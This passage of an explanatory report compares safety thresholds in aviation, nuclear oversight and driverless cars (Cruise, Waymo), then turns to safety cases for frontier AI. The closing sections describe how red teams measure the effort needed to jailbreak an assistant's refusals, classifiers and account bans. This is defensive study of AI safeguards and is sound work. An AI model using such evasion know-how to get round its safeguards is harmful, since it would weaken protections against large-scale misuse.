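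The FAA decides case by case on anything more severe. In *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007), which introduced the rule, the agency promises not to revoke an airline's approval solely because of a high shutdown rate. It will consider further action only if more shutdowns lead it to believe that the airline's corrections are insufficient. If it then finds a common cause or a systemic problem in the airline's programme, it may shorten the permitted diversion time or revoke the approval until the airline has corrected the problem. The 2008 guidance also lets the FAA distinguish a flaw in the engine's design, which may not be the airline's fault, from poor maintenance.

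Manufacturers and airlines had worried that a small airline could lose its approval after one shutdown. The FAA illustrates the problem with two fleets of twin-engine aircraft that fly 10 hours a day. A fleet of 100 aircraft accumulates 730,000 engine-hours a year, so it can have seven shutdowns in that time and stay below 0.01 per 1,000 hours. In a fleet of 10 aircraft, a single shutdown gives a rate of 0.014, and that shutdown stays in the average for a year.

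The limit of 0.01 in that illustration is what manufacturers must try to maintain across the world fleet for the longest diversions. An individual airline's threshold is twice as high, partly so that its ordinary reliability programme can work first. Chance still has a large effect on small fleets. The following figures assume that shutdowns are independent and that the true rate is exactly 0.01.

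| Aircraft in the fleet | Shutdowns in a year that exceed 0.02 | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 31% |
| 10 | 2 | 17% |
| 100 | 15 | less than 1% |

If the rule revoked approvals automatically, a sound airline with five aircraft could expect to lose its approval about every three years. The FAA's reluctance to revoke approvals is reasonable for an airline of that size. It is harder to justify for the largest fleet, where 15 shutdowns would be strong evidence of a real problem, but the FAA's promise not to revoke an approval because of the rate alone applies to both.

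The Air Line Pilots Association asked how far an airline would have to exceed the threshold before the FAA acted, and what the FAA would do. The FAA clarified the purpose of each rate. It did not set a second, higher threshold, so airlines know when they must investigate but not when they would lose their approval. The FAA also dropped a proposed paragraph on what it would do if the world fleet exceeded its limit, because it already had the discretion to act.

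Other objections concerned what counts as a shutdown. Continental and United complained that the proposed definition would count events in which the crew had not shut down the engine. The final definition excludes an engine that relights itself automatically or keeps running without producing the desired thrust. For passengers, an engine without usable thrust may be little better than one that has stopped. The rule partly makes up for this exclusion by requiring a separate 96-hour report when a crew can't get the desired thrust.

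British and European regulators objected to fixed rates for the world fleet because they thought a new aircraft could violate them immediately. The FAA replied that the rates apply to an aircraft approved without prior service experience only after 250,000 engine-hours. The European authorities tightened the required rate gradually as the diversion time increased, from 0.014 at 3 hours to 0.01 at 10 hours. The FAA preferred a single rate of 0.01 for all diversions beyond 3 hours, so that it would not have to reassess the engines each time a manufacturer sought a longer limit.

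According to the FAA, regulators once considered 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 hours the best achievable rate, but by 2007 the industry had reached 0.01 or lower. The FAA credits better designs and aggressive maintenance aimed at staying below the ETOPS limits. It was describing its own programme's success, and engines might have improved anyway. Still, the improvement suggests that a threshold can influence manufacturers and airlines even if crossing it leads only to an investigation.

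### The colour-coded reactor indicators

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) grades about a dozen indicators for each commercial reactor as Green, White, Yellow or Red, in order of increasing concern. One indicator is the rate of unplanned scrams, or rapid reactor shutdowns. *Archived FAQs* (2007) defines it as the number of unplanned scrams over the previous four quarters per 7,000 hours of critical operation, meaning operation with a self-sustaining chain reaction. Two scrams in 3,500 critical hours would give a rate of 4.

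According to the NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024), the agency set the limit for Green so that about 95% of plants would meet it. It set the other boundaries using risk models, which estimated how much more likely damage to the reactor core would become as the indicator worsened. White becomes Yellow at a scram rate that would add 1 in 100,000 to the annual probability of core damage, and Yellow becomes Red at a rate that would add 1 in 10,000. The NRC made no extra allowance for chance in the boundary between White and Yellow because it considered the colour only an indicator of performance, not a criterion for regulatory action.

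The NRC enters the colours in a table called the Action Matrix, along with inspection findings, which it grades in the same way. The table below follows the version in the NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026).

| Column | What puts a reactor there | Main response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All Green | Normal inspections |
| 2 | One or more White | The operator analyses the causes and the NRC inspects that analysis |
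| 3 | One Yellow | A broader inspection, including how far the problem extends |
| 4 | Several Yellow, or one Red | A still broader inspection, an assessment of safety culture, and a letter recording the operator's commitments |
| 5 | The NRC judges performance unacceptable | A shutdown order |

White findings that the operator discovered itself don't move a reactor out of the first column, which gives operators a reason to look for problems.

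For columns 1 to 4, the colours determine the column and the minimum inspection. Any departure from the prescribed range of actions needs approval from the NRC's Executive Director for Operations, who must inform the commissioners. In column 4, the letter is mandatory, but the NRC can choose whether to demand more information or order a shutdown.

A reactor moves to column 5 only if the NRC concludes that it lacks reasonable assurance that the operator can run the plant safely, for example because the operator has repeatedly failed to correct serious problems. The NRC must then order a shutdown. Unplanned scrams alone don't put a reactor in column 5, however many there are. A Red indicator by itself leads to column 4, where the reactor may keep running. The NRC says some margin remains even then before the risk to the public becomes undue.

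Some limits require a shutdown without this process. Each plant's technical specifications, which are part of its licence, include limits on radioactivity in the reactor coolant and on coolant leaks, and the operator must shut the reactor down soon after exceeding them. Chance has much less influence on these measurements of a single reactor's state than on the scram rate, which is a count of a few events over a year.

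The indicators are also slow. Operators submit their data about 21 days after each quarter ends, so scrams in early January can't change a reactor's column until late April. The NRC's regional staff can plan an inspection sooner if they expect a reactor to cross a threshold, and inspectors based at the plant monitor the reactor continuously.

### Criticism of the reactor regime

*The NRC's Reactor Oversight Process* (2011) reviews the programme's first decade. It was published by the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), an American advocacy group that served on the panel evaluating the programme's pilot. The review's main example of failure is the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found a hole the size of an American football in the reactor vessel head in March 2002. The NRC considered it the closest any American reactor had come to a meltdown since the Three Mile Island accident in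 1979. A month later, the agency presented its assessment of the preceding year, which rated Davis-Besse among the country's best performers.

This was partly because the indicators did not cover the problem. When the NRC first tested them against its own ratings of 17 plants, including Davis-Besse, which was rated average, they could generally distinguish poor plants from superior ones but were less effective for those in between. Some plants had poor ratings because of design faults or other problems for which no valid indicator existed. The agency expected inspectors to find these problems.

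At Davis-Besse, however, the NRC had reduced inspections because it considered the plant a good performer. UCS quotes the agency's own task force, which found that oversight had been minimal for much of the time coolant was leaking. Fewer inspections led to fewer findings, which seemed to confirm the good rating.

UCS also cites a 2006 government investigation that found the indicators Green more than 99% of the time. A high share of Green was expected, because the NRC chose the threshold so that about 95% of plants would never have exceeded it in the original data. But with so few indicators leaving Green, inspection findings almost always determine a reactor's column, and UCS argues that the colours assigned to findings are subjective. Unnamed people inside the NRC told UCS that managers changed a finding from Yellow to Green because they had no inspectors available for the extra work that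 Yellow would require. UCS's statistical evidence is weaker. It found that each of the NRC's four regions had five or six reactors outside the first column in an average quarter, and suggested that staffing might explain this, but called the evidence circumstantial.

The same review describes the Palo Verde plant in Arizona as a success. Its owner at first dismissed the warnings as isolated events and statistical anomalies. The worsening grades brought more inspections, which found more problems, until the owner replaced the senior managers and performance improved. The matrix reliably increased the pressure on the owner, but improvement was slow, and all three reactors spent more than four of the ten years outside the first column.

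According to the NRC's procedure, the inspection that follows a plant's move to column 4 now also examines whether the oversight programme responded properly to the earlier decline. This check resembles the meta-indicators of Ratiu and colleagues, but it begins only after a plant has reached the worst column in which it may still operate.

### When rollback is sound

Rollback has the advantage that the earlier version already exists and has an operating record, but that version's safety case must still hold in present conditions. UL 4600 requires developers to mitigate the risks of software updates, and reinstalling an old version is also an update. The developer therefore needs to check at least three things.

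- The new version has to be the likely cause. If cars with the old software show the same increase in incidents, the roads or the weather may have changed, and rollback won't help.
- The assumptions behind the old version have to be true now. It may have no evidence for streets that the fleet has entered since, or it may not work properly with replacement sensors.
- The faults that the new version corrected will return. The developer has to compare the total risk of the two versions, including any security weaknesses that have become public.

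Indicator data linked to software versions, which UL 4600 also requires, make the first check possible.

In the taxiing aircraft example, rollback would solve only part of the problem. Restoring the first barrier to its original setting would reduce the risk on that path to an overrun from about 1.5 times the baseline to about 1.3 times, but it would do nothing about the obscured markings. The old safety case would still understate how often the markings are obscured until the operator repainted them or revised the claim.

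If no earlier version has a valid safety case, or nobody can tell quickly whether one does, the operator should restrict or suspend the system instead.

### What restart conditions should state

A suspended fleet has no incidents because it isn't driving, so a low count during the suspension can't justify a restart. The NRC deals with a similar problem when old scrams drop out of the four-quarter calculation. If an indicator returns to Green before the required inspection is complete, the agency opens a substitute finding of the original colour, which keeps the reactor in its column until it passes the inspection.

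Restart conditions should therefore state what the operator must have found and repaired, and what evidence will show that the repair works. For a reactor in column 4, the NRC writes these conditions into its letter and wants them to be as clear and objective as possible. It then inspects whether the operator has met them, and looks for sustained improvement and for new events that reveal similar weaknesses. It can continue some extra oversight for up to two years after closing the original findings. The FAA, by comparison, restores a revoked approval when it is satisfied that the airline has corrected the problem, which gives the airline little idea of what evidence would be enough.

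The conditions should also specify who approves the restart, what limits apply at first, and what result would stop operation again. Requiring proof of a low incident rate is unrealistic, because the large fleet would have to drive 300 million km without an incident to show with 95% confidence that it met its budget. That would take 60 days at full size, or 600 days if the fleet restarted with a tenth of its cars.

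A partial restart still limits the harm if the repair has failed. At the tripled rate, a tenth of the fleet would have 0.45 incidents in 30 days, compared with 4.5 for the whole fleet. But with fewer incidents, the operator would learn about the failure ten times more slowly. It would therefore need leading indicators tied to the original cause, such as a count of missed pedestrians in labelled video from the first days of driving.

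### Fixed thresholds or case-by-case judgement

The best argument for fixing the response in advance is that people judge differently once they know what they stand to lose. A company with a grounded fleet loses money every day, and its engineers can nearly always find something unusual about an incident. Palo Verde's owner explained away a series of warnings in this way. Regulators can have similar incentives, if UCS's account of the changed findings is right. A company that sets a threshold before deployment commits itself before it knows whose project will suffer. Setting the threshold early also saves time and lets outsiders check whether the company kept to it.

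The best argument for case-by-case judgement is that the same indicator value can have very different causes. Two shutdowns at a small airline may be chance, a design flaw that affects every airline, or one mechanic repeating a mistake, and each needs a different response. A fixed rule also can't cover hazards that nobody foresaw. The FAA notes that a single event may justify corrective action while the overall rate is still within its limit. At Davis-Besse, the reactor needed to shut down although its indicators gave no warning.

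Severe automatic consequences can also distort the data. In the *Archived FAQs*, a utility argues that a manual scram should not count because the reactor was already subcritical (its chain reaction was no longer self-sustaining) and the scram was a conservative way to insert the control rods. If each scram could lead directly to suspension, operators would have even more reason to argue about definitions or to hesitate before a cautious shutdown.

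These arguments support setting the trigger and the early steps in advance and leaving the diagnosis and the permanent remedy to judgement, as both regimes largely do. Automatic suspension is easier to justify when an operator has directly measured a dangerous condition, such as a coolant leak above its limit, or when a count is so far above its threshold that chance is unlikely to explain it.

Neither regime has a general default for when an investigation takes too long. The FAA accepts that an airline may not have found the root cause when its report is due after 30 days, and the rule imposes no restriction in the meantime. A stricter scheme would apply a temporary restriction at a fixed point unless a named senior person gave written reasons for lifting it. If the large fleet had to stop when the cause was still unexplained after another 20 million km, the expected number of incidents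 before stopping would be 0.6, compared with 4.5 over a 30-day investigation.

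## What happened when field data contradicted claims about driverless cars?

Cruise and Waymo both ran driverless taxis in San Francisco in 2023, and both later had to explain conduct that their safety claims should have ruled out. Cruise, owned by General Motors, lost its California permits within a month and never returned to driverless service. Waymo, owned by Alphabet, kept its cars on the road while it changed their software. In November 2026 federal regulators were still asking whether the change had worked.

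### The Cruise collision

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was trapped underneath, and dragged her about 6 metres.

Cruise had designed the car to pull over after some collisions, because leaving the traffic lane usually lowers the risk of another crash. The claim that this manoeuvre would not itself injure anyone depended on the software correctly identifying what the car had hit and where. Exponent, an engineering firm that investigated for Cruise, concluded that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact.

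Cruise's staff detected the dragging within hours. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to review its conduct, reported in January 2024 that more than 100 employees knew about it before the company met officials the day after the incident.

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the permits, learned from another government agency that the car had moved again after first stopping. According to the DMV's *Order of Suspension* for Cruise's driverless testing, the video that Cruise presented ended at the first stop, and Cruise did not disclose the second movement. The DMV asked for the rest of the video and received it on 13 October.

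Cruise replied that it had shown officials the video several times, according to Bloomberg's *California Suspends Cruise's Robotaxi Permit in Blow to GM* (2023). Quinn Emanuel's account partly reconciles the two versions. Cruise's staff tried to play the whole video in some meetings, but a poor internet connection may have kept officials from seeing the end, and the staff did not describe the dragging aloud.

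The DMV suspended both of Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, 22 days after the collision and 11 days after it received the full video. According to the Times of San Diego, the DMV's two main reasons were that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The rule behind the testing order requires the DMV to suspend a permit immediately if a company's practices make that necessary for people's safety. Applying the rule takes judgement, and the DMV did not rely on any published indicator or threshold. Cruise's internal indicators were not public.

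The California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) set no end date for Cruise's suspension. According to KQED's *California DMV Pumps the Brakes on Cruise Driverless Taxis in San Francisco*, Cruise stopped its driverless cars in San Francisco when it learned of the decision. It stopped them in the rest of the country two days later.

In November 2023 Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars so that they would stay where they were after a collision of this kind. It estimated that, without the change, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise's driverless cars had covered about 5 million miles by then. At the estimated rate, the chance of at least one such collision in that distance is 5% to 39%, so an indicator that counted them would probably have given no warning. A leading indicator could have used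 minor and simulated collisions to measure how often the software correctly identified what a car had hit.

Cruise was later penalized for what it had told the authorities. In 2024 it agreed to pay $1.5 million to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, over incomplete crash reports. It also admitted to prosecutors that it had submitted a false report, and paid another $500,000. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service that December.

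### Waymo's cars and stopped school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may be crossing. The claim in question was that Waymo's cars would stop for such a bus and stay stopped until the signals ended.

Waymo designed its cars not to obstruct "priority vehicles", which include school buses. If a car had stopped for a school bus, the software could treat it as blocking the bus and make it drive on. Waymo described the fault to the regulator, NHTSA, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The feature was not new, but Waymo traced the fault to a release dated 20 August 2025, which made the feature unsafe by changing how the software predicts what other road users will do. Most of the fleet received the release in mid-September.

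| Date | Event | Days since the first known case |
|---|---|---|
| 22 September 2025 | Waymo's field monitoring records a car passing a bus | 0 |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation | 25 |
| 30 October | Waymo's Field Safety Committee approves an urgent software fix | 38 |
| 17 November | Waymo finishes installing the fix | 56 |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall | 71 |
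| 10 December | Waymo files the recall report, covering 3,067 vehicles | 79 |
| 9 November 2026 | NHTSA announces a query into whether the fix was adequate | 413 |

Field monitoring recorded the first case, but Waymo only later recognised it as the first. Its engineers identified the fault in October while analysing a rise in the rate at which its cars passed school buses. Waymo was therefore tracking something close to a safety performance indicator, and it led the engineers to a specific cause. Waymo has not published a threshold for that rate, in the recall report or elsewhere, so an outsider can't tell whether the rise crossed a limit set in advance or whether somebody just noticed it.

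NHTSA started its investigation after a media report that a Waymo car in Atlanta had stopped for a bus and then driven around it while children were getting off. In the *ODI Resume* (2025) that opened the investigation, NHTSA reasoned that similar cases had very likely happened before, because Waymo's cars were driving about 2 million miles a week. At that rate, the fleet covered about 16 million miles between the first known case and the end of the repair.

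The most systematic record came from the school district in Austin, Texas, whose buses carry cameras that film passing cars. In a letter, the district said it had documented 19 violations by 20 November. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* quotes the district's complaint that five of them happened after Waymo wrote on 5 November to reassure the district about software updates. These five don't by themselves show that the fix failed, because Waymo only began installing it on 5 November and some cars didn't get it until the 17th.

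Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November. Some of the 19 violations may not have led to a citation, which would explain part of the gap, but the August release may also not explain every case. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Atlanta's schools recorded nine violations between May 2025 and January 2026. Any that happened before the August release must have had another cause. This also weakens the case for a rollback, which Waymo does not mention in its recall report. Returning to the previous version would have removed the fault introduced in August, but that version might have had school bus faults of its own.

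### The restriction that Waymo refused

On 20 November, the Austin school district asked Waymo to stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., according to Community Impact's *Waymo recalls software after self-driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses* (2025). Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, then asked the company whether it had stopped or planned to, and whether it would file a recall.

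Waymo filed the recall but declined to suspend service. It said the update had already made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The district could not compel it to stop, and NHTSA asked about the restriction but did not impose one.

Complying with the request would have been expensive for a taxi company, since it covered a third of the day and both rush hours. But Waymo would have had to comply only on school days, in one city, and could have stopped once the district's cameras had recorded a few weeks without violations. Waymo relied instead on its own judgement that the fix worked.

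Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school* reported that on 1 December, two weeks after Waymo finished installing the fix, one of its cars passed an Austin school bus that had been stopped with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute. By late January, Waymo had received at least four violations in Austin since the fix, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*.

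Waymo's cars committed 19 violations in the first 13 weeks of the school year, or about 1.5 a week. At that rate, they would have committed about 10 in the next seven school weeks. If the true number was 4, the chance of four or fewer without any improvement is about 3%, assuming that the cars met as many buses as before. The fix therefore probably made violations rarer, as Waymo said, but the problem remained, as the district complained, and the claim that the cars stay stopped was still false.

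### Were the cars better than human drivers?

Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's Safety Board considered how often human drivers illegally pass school buses. Mauricio Peña, the company's chief safety officer, later said that its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers. He said people in Austin had illegally passed school buses more than 10,000 times a year before the district reduced the number.

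That comparison requires knowing how often each group of cars met a stopped bus. Suppose human drivers committed 5,000 violations in half a school year and Waymo's cars committed 20. Waymo would have the lower rate only if more than 1 of its cars met a stopped bus for every 250 human-driven cars that did. If the district had already halved the human violations to 2,500, Waymo would need more than 1 for every 125. The district's cameras counted the violations, but Waymo has not published how often its cars met stopped buses in Austin.

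The choice of exposure measure also changes how serious the problem looks. Twelve citations in 50 days, at 2 million miles a week, work out to about one per 1.2 million miles. Peña said Waymo's cars encounter school buses "thousands" of times a week across the country. If that means 3,000, the rate is about one citation per 1,800 encounters, which bears more directly on the claim.

None of the reported violations involved a collision, so an indicator based on crashes would have missed all of them. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman calls such patterns "risk hot spots" and wants a separate limit on breaking road rules that a company would have to meet regardless of its average crash rate. A restriction during school hours would have dealt with the hot spot and left the rest of the service running, which answers an objection Waymo could raise, that such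 limits may keep a car that would save lives off the road.

### A wrong answer from a remote assistant

*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes one of the later cases. The NTSB investigates accidents but can't enforce safety rules. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus picking up children. The car then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered no, and the car drove past the bus's extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The findings are preliminary, and the NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

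The car appears to have behaved correctly until a remote assistant gave it a wrong answer, so fixing its software for recognizing and responding to priority vehicles would not have been enough. In the terms of the bow-tie diagram, the assistant was a barrier that failed. Waymo could monitor this barrier directly by reviewing a sample of video and counting how often assistants misjudge a bus's signals, but it has not published such a figure.

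In November 2026, NHTSA said that most of the school bus incidents it had identified happened after Waymo reported the fix complete. Through a query covering 2,895 vehicles, the agency is examining whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

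Most of the incidents NHTSA counted came after the fix, which shows that the violations continued but not that their rate stayed the same. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before Waymo finished the repair, and the period afterwards may have been much longer. To compare the rates, an outsider would need the number of incidents and bus encounters in each period. NHTSA's filing marks the total number of incidents as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post about the filing. The absence of citations since March is also hard to judge without the number of bus encounters, particularly because that period includes the summer holidays.

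### What Waymo and Aurora publish

On its website, Waymo compares its crash rates per million miles, at several levels of severity, with estimates for human drivers in the cities where it operates. These rates are lagging indicators, and they don't include incidents such as a car passing a stopped school bus without hitting anyone.

Waymo has described its safety case without releasing it. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (2023), by Favarò and colleagues at Waymo, explains how the company argues that no unreasonable risk remains. The argument covers the vehicle's equipment, its driving behaviour and how Waymo runs the fleet, and it includes a comparison of predictions made before a release with performance afterwards. A later Waymo paper sets out criteria for approving new software, but neither paper gives the numerical limits that a release has to meet.

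Aurora, which began running driverless trucks in Texas in 2025, published the structure of its safety case in 2021. The top claim is that its vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. Five claims support it: the vehicles are proficient, fail-safe, continuously improving, resilient and trustworthy. The branch on continuous improvement covers finding and correcting safety problems while the vehicles are in use. Readers can see which claims should have indicators, but the framework gives no thresholds or current values for them.

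Companies have understandable reasons to keep thresholds private, since a published limit could help competitors and a lawyer could quote it in court after a crash. But secrecy keeps outsiders from checking whether a company followed its own rule. Waymo's recall report is unusually informative and names the committees that made the decisions and when they met, but even this report omits the rate that worried the engineers and the level they considered acceptable.

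A company could instead disclose its thresholds confidentially to a regulator. If the regulator had the staff and legal power, it could then check the company's decisions without making the thresholds public.

### The United Nations rules

Many countries outside the United States approve new types of vehicle under UN regulations. One of these, Regulation No. 157, has been in force since 2021 and covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways while the driver attends to something else. It requires manufacturers to monitor vehicles in use for safety-relevant incidents, have a process for correcting any safety gaps they find, and report critical incidents to the authority that approved the vehicle.

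In January 2026, a UN working party approved the draft of a broader regulation for automated driving systems and sent it to the main vehicle forum for a vote in June. Under the 1958 treaty behind these regulations, countries have six months to object before a new regulation enters into force, so it would not have been binding by November 2026 even if the forum had approved it in June. The draft combines an audit of the manufacturer's safety management system with a safety case, physical tests, and in-service monitoring and reporting.

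If a country finds that vehicles do not conform to their approved type and endanger safety, the treaty also lets it prohibit their sale and use until the manufacturer corrects the fault. The United States has not joined the treaty, so these rules would not bind Waymo or Aurora there.

### California's revised rules

California adopted revised autonomous vehicle rules on 28 April 2026. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists new reporting on system failures, hard braking and stuck vehicles, along with distance driven and broader collision reports.

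A company that applies to carry the public must also describe its safety case. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires the description to cover malfunctions, the safety of the intended function, artificial intelligence, cybersecurity and operations. The DMV may consult outside experts and ask for more information. For a fully driverless car, the application must include the collision reports, braking events and immobilisations from the previous 12 months, but the article sets no maximum number for any of them.

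It does set a minimum testing distance. A company with ordinary cars needs 50,000 miles (about 80,000 km) at each stage of testing, which is less than 0.03% of the 300 million km that the fleet in the earlier example needed. With 95% confidence, 80,000 km without an incident rules out only rates above about 1 incident in 27,000 km. Testing over this distance can reveal frequent faults, but it provides almost no evidence about serious crashes.

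The article also requires an updated safety case when a company applies to change the operating conditions in its permit. The company has to support the update with data from road tests or simulation, and usually with 25,000 more test miles. This duty depends on the company's plans rather than on field data, so worsening indicators would not trigger it if the company's service stayed the same.

Since 1 July 2026, police have been able to issue a "Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance" to a manufacturer whose car commits a moving violation, according to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The notices could become a useful lagging indicator because the company doesn't decide what to count. But an officer has to notice the violation, so the number of notices will also depend on how closely police watch these cars.

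Local emergency officials can now order driverless cars out of an area, and a company has to direct its cars to leave within two minutes of the message. The DMV can limit a company's fleet size, locations, speed or operation in certain weather. Its action against Waymo in November 2026 is an example of such a restriction.

### Waymo's freeway restriction

In April and May 2026, Waymo's cars failed to recognise closed ramps and construction zones on freeways in Arizona and California. The company paused freeway rides in May and recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles in June. After freeway rides resumed, three of its cars entered an active construction closure near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. In early November another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic, as CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026) reported.

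On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any Californian freeway, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". It noted that the latest incidents had happened despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo had taken corrective action. Waymo said there had been no injuries or collisions. It also restricted its freeway service in other states.

This claim also concerned a particular behaviour, and repeated incidents after a recall contradicted it. The DMV cited recurring incursions, not a rate above a published limit. Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reported that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling, so the most visible indicator was improving while its cars were driving into places where people were working.

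The restriction on Waymo is much narrower than the suspension of Cruise. Waymo can still carry passengers on surface streets and test on freeways with a specialist behind the wheel, so it can collect evidence about its repair without sending driverless cars into freeway construction zones. Before it can run driverless cars on freeways again, it has to show the DMV that they detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and similar situations. The DMV has not published how many construction zones the cars must handle correctly or what failure rate it would accept.

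## Can a safety case for a frontier AI model rest on deployment indicators?

School bus cameras filmed Waymo's cars breaking the rule the company said they would follow. A company that runs a general-purpose AI model can't count on having such a record, because the worst harm might happen months after a conversation, where the company can't see it. Researchers have proposed safety cases for these models that use indicators, mainly to test claims about safeguards. Concluding from working safeguards that a model is acceptably safe still depends largely on expert judgement.

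### The 2024 proposals

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes how a developer could write a safety case for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The developer would write the case before a major decision such as a release, a separate team or outside body would review it, and senior managers or a regulator would make that decision. In the paper's sample case, the risk is unacceptable if the system has a probability of 1 in 10 million or more per year of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths.

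Early safety cases were expected to use "inability" arguments, which claim that a model isn't capable enough to cause catastrophic harm. Most of the evidence for these arguments comes from capability tests before release. Once a model is capable enough to cause such harm, the developer has to argue that safeguards prevent it or that the model won't cause it, and deployment data become more important.

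Buhl and colleagues want developers to keep updating the safety case after release. For example, if the case estimates how often the model refuses harmful requests, the developer should track how often it actually does. The developer should also name the conditions for an update, such as a fixed date, a major enhancement, or a new jailbreak (a technique for getting round a model's safeguards). Their sample case allows for a year of expected improvements in prompting and supporting software, and requires a new safety case once improvements exceed that allowance.

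*Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (2024), another early proposal, rates sixteen possible safety arguments on practicality, strength and suitability for very powerful systems. None gets the top rating on every criterion, but monitoring is among the three that come closest.

Few researchers have connected the two ideas since. Of the 112 studies reviewed in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, at most 10% link claims to operational monitoring and governance actions. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues suggest in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?* that a team responding to a jailbreak on social media could consult the safety case to decide whether existing safeguards are sufficient. They wrote the paper for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. They also admit that nobody can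 yet write a full and correct safety case for frontier AI.

### A safety case for safeguards against misuse

In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), several of whom were at the AI Security Institute, work through a safety case for an imaginary developer. The developer offers an AI assistant through its own servers, and tests have shown that, without safeguards, the assistant could give real help with some kind of large-scale harm.

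The top claim is that the assistant does not increase the risk of that harm above a set limit, which could be a number of expected deaths or an amount of damage per year. Three claims support it:

- The assistant can push the risk above the limit only by helping novices along one particular route to harm.
- If the safeguards stay in place and the developer follows its policies, this help will not push the risk above the limit.
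- The safeguards will stay in place and keep working.

A novice here is someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. Expert assessment of capability tests supports the first claim. That claim could be false, without any change in the safeguard measurements, if the assistant gave dangerous help to experts, or to novices by another route.

The safeguards include training the model to refuse, classifiers that check requests and answers, identity checks, account bans, and rewards for people who report jailbreaks. The developer also updates the model and classifiers every 24 hours to fix weaknesses it has found.

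To estimate how much effort it takes to defeat these safeguards, experts first write a set of harmful requests that represents the route to harm. The developer then pays members of a red team to attack the safeguards and try to get useful answers to these requests. The developer grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model's answer). The grades are used to plot a curve for each member that relates time spent to requests fulfilled.

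The developer tests account bans separately, because constant bans would interrupt the main test. It lets red team members continue after an offence that would have got them banned, but adds the estimated time it would take to get a new account. A second team makes this estimate by trying to get past the identity checks, and experts adjust it for illegal methods the team can't try.

The result is conservative only if the red team is better at finding weaknesses than novices are. Clymer and colleagues therefore want the developer to pay bonuses for success, replace weak performers, and exclude anyone who owns shares in the company. These precautions matter because the measurement can overstate how well the safeguards work. If the red team gets bored, for example, it will take longer to find weaknesses, and the safeguards will appear to have improved.

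### From effort to expected harm

The next step turns this effort into a risk estimate. For any situation, the expected harm per year is

*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*.

Here *a* is the number of attempts per year, *D* is the damage from a successful attempt, *p*(*t*) is the probability that someone who invests time *t* succeeds, and *f*(*t*) describes how much time people are willing to invest. The assistant's "uplift" is *R* with the protected assistant available minus *R* with no assistant.

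The model represents safeguards as a delay. Suppose a novice makes *Q* requests a month and needs *r* answers. Getting them takes *r*/*Q* months from an unprotected assistant and *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) months from one with safeguards, where *E*(*r*) is the time spent evading the safeguards. The probability of success is the same in both cases.

The formula for the existing risk appears to contain a misprint. It uses the probability of success with an unprotected assistant, but under the definitions it should use the probability with no assistant. As printed, the formula would usually make the uplift negative, which would mean that releasing the assistant reduced misuse.

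The numbers in this example are invented to show the calculation. Suppose experts expect 16 attempts a year at an attack that would cause $1 billion of damage. The red team finds that evading the safeguards takes as long as the useful work, so someone who works for 4 months makes only 2 months' progress.

| Time invested | Attempts per year | Success with no assistant | Success with unprotected assistant | Success with protected assistant |
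|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 10 | 0.05% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| 4 months | 5 | 0.2% | 1.6% | 0.4% |
| 8 months | 1 | 0.8% | 6.4% | 1.6% |
| Expected damage per year | | $23 million | $184 million | $46 million |

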